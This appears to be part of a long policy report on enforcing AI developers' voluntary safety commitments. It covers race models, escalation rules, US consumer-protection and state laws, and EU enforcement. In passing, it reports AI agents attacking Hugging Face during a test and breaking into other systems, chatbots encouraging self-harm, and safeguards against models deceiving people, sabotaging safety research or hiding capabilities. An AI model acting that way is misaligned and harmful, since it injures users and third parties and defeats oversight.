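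Developers can respond to the voluntary system in five ways: commit, comply and punish a partner that cheats; commit and comply without punishing; commit and cheat; refuse and openly take risks; or refuse and play safe anyway. If an outside institution does the punishing, the first two become one, leaving four. The simulation follows 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. The table gives the results for the version in which rivals punish each other.

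| Risk of disaster | Better for both developers | Punishing all unsafe play | Punishing only broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Strong, cheap punishment suppresses useful risk-taking | Most players refuse to commit and openly take risks |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Much unsafe play remains if punishing is costly | Players who commit and punish cheats dominate at lower risks, and players who are safe without committing at higher ones |
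| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play dominates | Safe play dominates |

The voluntary system has the clearest advantage when nobody knows how risky the technology is. Blanket punishment then risks stifling harmless innovation, while voluntary commitment lets developers take risks openly when that is beneficial. An overseer that knew the risk was high would have much less reason to let developers refuse to commit. The voluntary system also needs effective punishment, since developers who commit and then act unsafely start to appear when punishing them is costly. When Han and colleagues halved the strength of the institution's punishment, the results in the middle range got worse.

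Developers in the middle range commit even though refusing brings no punishment, because committed players play unsafe against anyone who refuses, so a refuser gains no head start. Anthropic's revised policy, under which it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, is somewhat similar. But Anthropic judges for itself whether that condition holds, and its competitors have made no binding agreement in return.

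The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt bystanders, unsafe development would be best for society over a much smaller range of risks, and that range might vanish for an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon. The finding about over-regulation is therefore more relevant to ordinary product flaws than to the dangers that frontier safety policies mostly address. The model also assumes that developers can see each other's moves, which real developers often can't. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of this type assume a winner-takes-all race, though several AI developers might prosper together.

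### Writing the escalation rule

An escalation rule states what evidence or conduct will lead an overseer to treat a developer more harshly or more mildly. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) lists tit for tat and the enforcement pyramid as one approach to enforcement, and responding to a company's reasons for non-compliance as another. A rule can use both, so that the overseer decides what help to offer based on the reason for the breach and how harshly to act based on the evidence.

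The rule for escalating penalties has to bind the overseer too. In *Cooperation deterrence and the ecology of regulatory enforcement*, companies are tempted to evade the law and agencies to enforce it strictly against everyone, and cooperation lasts only if both resist. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) adds that gradual escalation has been hard to put into practice. It suggests that officials like the enforcement pyramid partly because it supports their professional autonomy, which a written rule would limit.

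Here is one possible rule, with evidence requirements based on the earlier example of a check that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of compliant developers.

| Step | Evidence required | What the overseer does | Time to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | One alarm, such as a failed check or a credible tip | Asks for an explanation, orders a second check and offers help | 14 days |
| Formal finding | Two independent alarms | Publishes the finding and holds back any release whose safety is in doubt | 30 days, with the hold lasting until the developer cures the breach |
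| Loss of good standing | Three independent alarms or documents that prove the breach, plus a missed deadline or a deliberate breach | Imposes a fine larger than the gain, withdraws benefits and places inspectors on site | At least three years if the breach was deliberate; otherwise until an auditor confirms the cure |
| Restriction | Proof that the breach continues, or of a second deliberate breach within five years | Bars the developer from releasing new frontier models | Until two audits by different firms find it in compliance |

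Most cases start with the inquiry, where a company that misread its commitment can explain itself without public embarrassment. If the commitment was unclear, the 14-day period should start only after the overseer has clarified it. Any later extension should come with a published reason.

However, letting a developer cure a breach without penalty at the first two steps can encourage the first breach. Suppose a developer launches without the promised tests, earns its extra $300 million, and then runs the tests within 30 days of the formal finding. If the case ends there, the developer keeps the money and pays no penalty, so it has a strong incentive to commit the breach. (Companies in Harrington's model violate in the ordinary group for the same reason.) A cure should therefore close the case only if the developer gained little from the breach or gives up the gain. In this example, the developer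 could withdraw the model until the tests were complete and hand over the profits it had made.

The overseer should be able to skip steps on three grounds:

1. If a breach could cause severe or irreversible harm, the overseer may impose a temporary hold after a single alarm. It must review the hold within seven days and lift it if a second check finds nothing.
2. If documents prove that a developer lied or destroyed records, the case goes straight to loss of good standing.
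3. If a developer repeats the same breach within three years, the case starts one step above where the last one ended, provided the overseer has the evidence which that step requires.

A hold is only a precaution, but it will feel like a punishment to a developer. The seven-day limit stops an overseer from using holds to punish developers without proof.

The overseer has to give companies in the target group a realistic prospect of returning to good standing, because that prospect is why they comply in Harrington's model. But if they can return too soon, losing good standing isn't much of a threat. In the earlier example, a patient developer that could return after one year would lose only $201 million, less than the $300 million it gained. The three-year minimum for deliberate breaches raises the loss to $543 million.

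A developer under stricter oversight should have to do more than wait before it returns to lighter oversight. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes a scheme in which a company's treatment depends on whether it has adopted cleaner technology as well as on its record, and argues that this would increase deterrence. An overseer could similarly require an AI developer to install something that makes another violation harder, such as software that blocks a launch until an auditor has signed off the tests. The overseer would then rely less on the developer's good intentions after its return.

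### When one breach is enough, or procedures are too slow

Gradual escalation assumes that early breaches will not be catastrophic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue against relying on this assumption. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. They call a world of lightly regulated AI companies "untenable" and want governments to build the capacity to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and then to halt it.

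No penalty after the fact can deal with a catastrophe. A fine can't collect more than a company owns, and after a severe enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect it. When breaking a commitment could cause irreversible harm, the overseer should require proof of compliance before the dangerous step. For example, a developer would have to show that its weights were secure before it trained a model above a certain capability, instead of paying a fine after someone had stolen them.

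This is a reason to abandon gradualism for a few promises but not all. Rasmusen (1995) offers some support for treating promises so differently. In his model, which includes the social cost of convicting innocent people, both the best penalty and the care courts should take sometimes jump as the harm increases. An overseer could likewise investigate more carefully and punish more harshly when a breach might kill people.

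If Barnett and Scher are right about the default outcome, even this would not be enough, because a developer could keep every promise it had made and still build a system it could not control. An escalation rule cannot fix promises that are too weak. The two approaches do overlap, however, because an overseer that can inspect data centres and stop a particular training run already has part of what a general halt would require.

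Developers may also release models faster than officials can complete a case. A later penalty deters less, for the same reason that a later exclusion does. If a case takes two years, as one in the European Union does between the first letter and the Court, a patient developer deciding whether to commit a breach treats the $820 million penalty like an immediate one of $664 million. Deterring a $300 million breach then requires a 45% chance of detection instead of 37%. For an impatient developer, the $389 million penalty shrinks to $97 million, which would not deter the same breach even if detection were certain.

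Fixed deadlines help because, under the rule above, a case can go from the first alarm to a formal finding in about two weeks if the second check is quick. Attaching the case to the developer rather than the model also helps, because a developer could otherwise retire the model, release a slightly different one and argue that the case was now irrelevant. The overseer should also have its auditors and tests ready before a launch, because finding a qualified team may take longer than the investigation.

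Some cases will still be slow, particularly if a developer challenges the finding in court. The overseer could keep the temporary hold in place during the case, as long as an independent judge agrees that the danger justifies it. The developer would then gain nothing by delaying the case, and might even want a quick decision.

### Wrongful penalties and the decision to sign

Penalties also fall on some developers that have done nothing wrong. Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, adds mistakes of this kind to the two-group model, where they affect both who pays a fine and who moves between the groups. The effect on deterrence is easy to calculate. If a compliant developer faces a probability q of a wrongful penalty S, compliance no longer makes it safe, and the condition becomes

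(p − q) × S ≥ G

With S at $820 million and G at $300 million, p must exceed q by 37 percentage points. The table shows what happens if the overseer runs the check once a year and waits for more alarms before imposing the penalty.

| Alarms required | Breaches penalised | Compliant developers penalised | Difference | Yearly cost of errors to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 10% | 70 points | $82 million |
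| Two | 64% | 1% | 63 points | $8 million |
| Three | 51% | 0.1% | 51 points | $0.8 million |

Penalizing a developer only after a third alarm misses nearly half of all breaches, but it still deters a patient developer and cuts the cost to honest developers by 99%. An impatient developer needs a difference of 77 points and would not be deterred in any row. A launch hold that cost it $500 million would lower the required difference to 34 points, and three alarms would then be enough. The calculation depends on the checks being independent, so an overseer should not count the same misleading document three times.

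These errors matter even more when a developer can refuse to sign. Suppose keeping its promises costs an honest developer $150 million a year, and good standing is worth $200 million. If a single alarm triggers a penalty, the expected cost of errors raises the total to $232 million, so the developer is better off not signing. If a penalty requires three alarms, the total is only about $151 million, so the developer signs.

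Penalties therefore need not deter honest developers from signing if the findings are reliable. Even if the fine rose from $1 million to $1.2 billion, errors under the three-alarm rule would cost an honest developer only about $2 million a year. The increase would mainly deter developers that expected to break their promises. That has some value, because if a developer openly refuses instead of signing and cheating, customers and governments know it has not made the promise, and a legislature can decide whether to make the promise compulsory.

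Raising the benefits of good standing is usually a better way to strengthen the system than raising fines, because larger benefits both deter breaches and make signing more attractive, while larger fines only deter breaches. But the benefits must not be so valuable that a government feels unable to withdraw them. Good standing should also require a minimum set of commitments that an auditor can test, or a company could collect the benefits while promising almost nothing.

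### Rivals outside the system

A developer that signs may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, and competition from that rival increases the gain from a breach. If the gain doubled from $300 million to $600 million, the chance of detection needed to deter a patient developer would rise from 37% to 73%.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race of this kind on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, choosing between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The winner received a large prize but could lose all their earnings in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

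Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, though they had expected safer play at the higher risk. People were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 for a player who was level in the race and had just played safe. People also played unsafe more often when they fell behind.

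If developers behave like this, restraining their rivals may do more than raising their penalties. The evidence is only suggestive, because the findings about rivals came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and they don't establish cause and effect. The participants also played for small sums, and a random setback differs somewhat from a penalty that an overseer imposes for a known breach.

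Theory supports the same conclusion. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. In this model, ways of making commitments binding help only in some circumstances.

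Strict rules can also move activity out of sight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that governments that restrict access to AI without offering supervised alternatives push users towards places with minimal oversight. It cites a network that evaded restrictions by smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The paper is about access to open-weight models, not safety commitments, but a developer could similarly move its riskier projects to a subsidiary that had signed nothing. Commitments should therefore cover every company under the same control.

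The obvious way to deal with domestic rivals is to make the most important commitments compulsory for every developer. Until then, a government can reserve its contracts and its most useful assistance for signatories, which offsets part of what they lose by being careful. Neither measure has much effect on a foreign rival that wants nothing from that government.

A developer facing such a rival could have the right to be excused from a promise if it showed the overseer that an outside company had already released a comparable model without the safeguard in question. The overseer would publish its decision. This would be better than letting each developer decide for itself when its lead had become too small. But excusing developers might also spread unsafe behaviour from one company to the next, as seems to have happened in the experiment, so relief should cover only promises whose value depends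 on what rivals do. That could include a promise to pause, which may achieve little if a competitor carries on, but not a promise to secure model weights, which protects them from theft whatever competitors do.

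## Penalties and rewards in the United States

An escalation rule needs an overseer that can move a developer from one step to the next, and the United States has no such overseer for voluntary AI commitments. Instead, different people control a range of penalties, most of which predate frontier AI. The table lists them roughly from mild to severe.

| Response | Who can use it | Evidence needed | Use against frontier developers |
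|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism and ratings | Anyone | Public documents | Frequent |
| Investor and customer pressure | Shareholders and customers | Whatever changes their minds; a lawsuit by investors needs a false or misleading statement that matters to them | Anthropic has warned investors that a federal inquiry could be costly |
| Loss of government contracts | Government agencies | A breach of contract, or the agency's own judgement | Used against Anthropic in 2026, though not for breaking a safety promise |
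| Consumer-protection action | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or a practice that seriously harms them | An FTC inquiry into several companies; state lawsuits against OpenAI |
| Penalty under a state AI safety law | California's attorney general, and New York's from 2027 | Proof that a developer broke its own safety policy, failed to report an incident or made a false statement | A watchdog has accused OpenAI of a breach |
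| Court order | A judge, usually at a government's request | Proof that the company broke the law | Eight states have asked for orders against OpenAI |

### Reputation, investors and contracts

Public criticism is quick and takes few resources, and it may have led Google to publish its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner. But publishing a report requires little of a developer, and no developer has yet given up a profitable launch because of a poor grade.

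Customers can hurt a developer by leaving, but they cannot see whether it protects its model weights, and most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A large business customer could write the safety promise into its contract and claim damages or cancel if the developer broke the promise, without having to persuade a regulator to act.

Investors are becoming more important as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. In the filing, it warned that an FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts, so a listed developer takes an extra legal risk if it falsely tells shareholders that it follows its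 safety policy. But investors also want revenue, and may accept a skipped test if it speeds up a release.

The government can also withdraw its business. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. The episode shows that the government is willing to drop a leading developer, but it did so because the company would not loosen a restriction, which is close to the opposite of punishing a company for breaking a safety commitment.

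An agency could use contracts to support safety commitments by requiring its suppliers to follow their published policies and report incidents promptly. If a supplier breached these terms, the agency could suspend new orders until the supplier corrected the breach. Suppliers would at least know in advance what would lose them the contract.

### How a broken promise becomes deception

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Since the late 1990s it has used the ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even where no law had required them to make those promises. A safety policy could work the same way. To show deception, the agency has to prove three things:

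1. The company made a claim or left out something important.
2. The claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers who interpreted it reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that a developer meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer states on its website that an outside auditor tests its safeguards before every release, and then releases a model without that test. The developer's records would show that the claim was false, and a hospital choosing between two chatbots might well have relied on it.

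If a developer's website said only that the company was "committed to robust safety", the FTC would have to establish what a reasonable customer takes "robust" to mean, and the company could cite almost any safety work as proof that it had kept its word. The White House Accord's "we believe each company should" and xAI's "may utilize" would give the agency even less basis for a claim.

Even a precise promise may not be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. Parents care whether a chatbot is safe for their children, but it is less clear that anyone chooses a chatbot because its weights are protected from foreign spies. The FTC usually presumes that a company's explicit claims are material, since the company chose to make them, but the company can dispute this. It would have a decent argument if it made the promise to governments at a summit that few of its customers have heard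 of.

Deception law also applies only when a company's conduct differs from its claims. If a developer openly drops a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, it is hard to accuse the developer of misleading people, since they can read the new version.

The FTC can avoid some of these problems by alleging that a practice is unfair. It then does not have to prove that the company made a promise, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury. This approach may suit a case about AI agents that break into other organisations' systems, though the agency would still need to identify the injured consumers.

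A company that loses a first case to the FTC may not have to pay much. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not recover money for consumers by going straight to court, as it usually had. A company accused of deception for the first time therefore often settles by accepting an order to stop. If it breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, without a fine, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

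This is a form of graduated sanction, and the second penalty was large enough to matter to any company. But the first breach drew almost no penalty, and the second penalty came seven years after the order, so this approach would hardly deter an impatient developer.

### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)).

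The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. A deception case would need both kinds of evidence, because the FTC would have to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming the companies.

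As of 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had announced no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the FTC could close this one without bringing a case.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right about the logs, a company will find it harder to treat an incident as an unforeseeable accident. It might still argue that it never told customers such an incident could not happen.

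Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that both companies have used to examine incidents. METR has seen records that would be useful in a case against a developer, so its inclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the FTC suspects it of anything. But if a law enforcement agency regularly obtains evaluators' notes, developers may show evaluators less. Congress or the FTC could reduce this problem by specifying when an evaluator must hand over its notes.

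### Lawsuits by states

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and have moved faster. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true.

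According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states want civil penalties and court orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading safety claims. They also cite AI-related cybersecurity incidents as evidence of how the company manages risk. Their case is still mainly about what OpenAI told ordinary users, especially teenagers and their parents. A victory would help establish that safety claims are enforceable, but it would do little to show whether promises to secure model weights or pause training are enforceable too.

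Penalties under state consumer laws could be much larger than the fines in laws written for AI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that a similar strategy won $942 million from Meta. State consumer laws typically set a penalty for each violation, and one misleading claim can reach many people. At $10,000 per violation, for example, a court that counted 30,000 misled users separately could impose $300 million.

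### When a safety policy becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes the need to prove that a promise mattered to consumers. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The framework must address catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

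Under SB 53, a developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so a watchdog or an injured member of the public cannot do so if the attorney general decides not to.

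The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Instead of publishing their assessments of models they use internally, developers must send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the state still gets some information about models that the public never sees.

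New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies similar duties to large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee these developers. The office may matter more than the fines because its staff will be responsible for reading what developers file.

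These laws let each company choose its own commitments, however vague, and California lets a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The legal duty is still better than a voluntary one because a company can no longer quietly ignore a commitment that is still in its framework.

#### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute about SB 53 began a few weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's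 new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report.

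This defence has two problems. OpenAI published its clarification with the model, when it could easily have amended the framework beforehand. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on measures of autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". This evidence does not prove that the model had the kind of autonomy the framework meant, but OpenAI had good reason to settle the question before launch.

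California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the office brought a case, a court would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The exemption for good-faith statements might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. The most useful result would be a ruling on whether ambiguous wording should be interpreted against the company that wrote it. If so, the company will have a reason to write clearly.

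### Liability protection as a reward

A government can also reward developers that keep their promises. In 2025 Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that volunteered to meet them. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. If a certifying body did its job badly, the government could revoke its authority, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

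The first version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved body had certified the model. The 2025 text of another bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

OpenAI already faces dozens of private lawsuits, and the cost of losing them is hard to predict, so even a rich developer would value this protection. The arrangement could also start with willing companies, without waiting for a law that binds every company.

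If a certified model helps a customer injure people, protecting the developer from lawsuits may leave the victims unable to sue anyone who could compensate them. The protection would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent harms that no certifier has thought of. Competing certifiers might attract developers by being lenient, much as the Indian pollution auditors did when factories chose and paid them.

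The trade is more attractive if the protection is limited. It should cover only misuse that a reasonable safeguard would not have stopped, and it should lapse for any model whose developer deliberately skipped a promised test or lied to the certifier. A fund paid for by certified developers could still compensate victims. Ball's version was already limited to misuse by customers, so it would not obviously have protected OpenAI when its own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

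### The case for letting companies police themselves

The Trump administration has favoured letting AI companies police themselves. Trump called the Accord a "constitution" for doing so, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, described it as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". There are good arguments for this approach. Developers understand their models better than legislators do, and can change a test in a week, whereas a law might take years. A badly chosen legal rule could make developers spend money on a danger that has passed.

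Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. The association counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. His argument is less persuasive for frontier safety laws such as SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that size can afford to follow a policy it wrote itself.

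The incidents of 2026, and the delays in reporting some of them, are also evidence against relying on companies to police themselves. In October the president's AI task force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately, so even an administration that prefers voluntary commitments evidently concluded that it could not leave incident reporting to the companies' judgement.

Consumer law makes self-policing more useful. Suppose a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor, as the Accord's milestones suggest. Hiring one was voluntary, but if the announcement is false, the FTC or a state has a much stronger case than the Accord's own wording would give it.

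### Would Washington use its strongest penalties?

The most severe penalty would be to stop a company from releasing or running a model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have this power over catastrophically risky models. The government would be reluctant to use it against a company whose models it needed or hoped would beat China's.

The FTC is also less protected from political pressure than it once was. Trump dismissed its two Democrats in 2025, and only two of its five seats are now filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Ferguson helps promote the AI industry while investigating it, because he co-chairs the president's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as apparently aimed more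 at American leadership in AI than at regulation.

Recent events at Nvidia, which signed the Accord, show how close a signatory can be to the US government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump and his vice-president pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did so 11 days after he left. Earlier, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected chip smuggling. The department passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure and placed trade restrictions on the customer this November, so the referral does not prove that Nvidia received a favour.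 But a developer with similar access could reasonably expect a chance to persuade officials not to impose a severe penalty.

The threat of a penalty encourages compliance only if a company can avoid the penalty by keeping its commitments. If developers believe that penalties depend on their relations with the White House, they will work on those relations instead of on compliance. The treatment of Anthropic could encourage that belief. The company told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and it is the only developer the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony. However, Anthropic has also reported several serious incidents, which may be reason enough for this treatment.

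State attorneys general make the system harder to capture, because a company would have to win over many enforcers instead of one. Seven of the eight who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, so the president's support for the industry evidently did not restrain them. California, which is governed by Democrats, sued separately in November. The drawback is that different enforcers may interpret the same promise differently.

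### Federal pre-emption

The states can play this role only as long as federal law allows it. Under pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The administration has been trying to remove state AI laws for a year. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

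Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. But pressure can work without a legal victory. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026 before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

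Congress could settle the matter but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the current leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the areas in which states have done most to make safety promises enforceable. General consumer laws would still apply, so suits like those against OpenAI could continue.

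An earlier draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce a state bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers.

Since then, Democrats have won majorities in both houses, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. Under her outline of 19 November, it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act will therefore probably remain the main American laws on frontier safety policies for at least the first part of 2027.

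A federal minimum would suit a system of voluntary commitments fairly well, because states could keep experimenting while every developer met the same basic duties. The bill would have to specify who decides whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. If Congress required incident reports within five days and set fines of up to $10 million, New York's law would have the shorter deadline but the smaller fine. Comparing the laws duty by duty would keep New York's deadline and apply the federal fine, but comparing the laws as a whole would invite years of litigation.

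## The European Union's steps from dialogue to fines

In the European Union, a single overseer, the European Commission's AI Office, can take every step from informal talks with a frontier developer to fining it. The office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a thousandth of the compute at which California's law starts to apply, so the EU rules also cover many companies far from the frontier.

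### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

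The Act leaves open how much testing or protection is enough, and the Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts drafted the Code and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way, so a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show the AI Office that it complies.

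Signatories get a mild form of good standing. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. These benefits are probably worth much less than the $200 million a year in the earlier example, because signatories have the same legal duties and face the same maximum fine as non-signatories.

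Most of the relevant developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral's signature is surprising because METR lists no safety framework from it under the Seoul commitments. The code's legal backing apparently made it harder to ignore than a summit declaration, although signing doesn't show that Mistral complies.

In July 2025 xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. Because it did not sign the other chapters, xAI has to find its own way to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

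Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

### A year of dialogue

For the first year, the duties were law but the Commission could not enforce them. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office would use the time to help developers comply, "in particular" those that followed the Code. The Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues to learn how developers assess and reduce risks and to improve their methods. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he saw the dialogues from the companies' side. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's approach in this period as very cooperative.

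The AI Office relied on what each company was willing to share. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, however. Pisonero Hernández reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" from August 2026.

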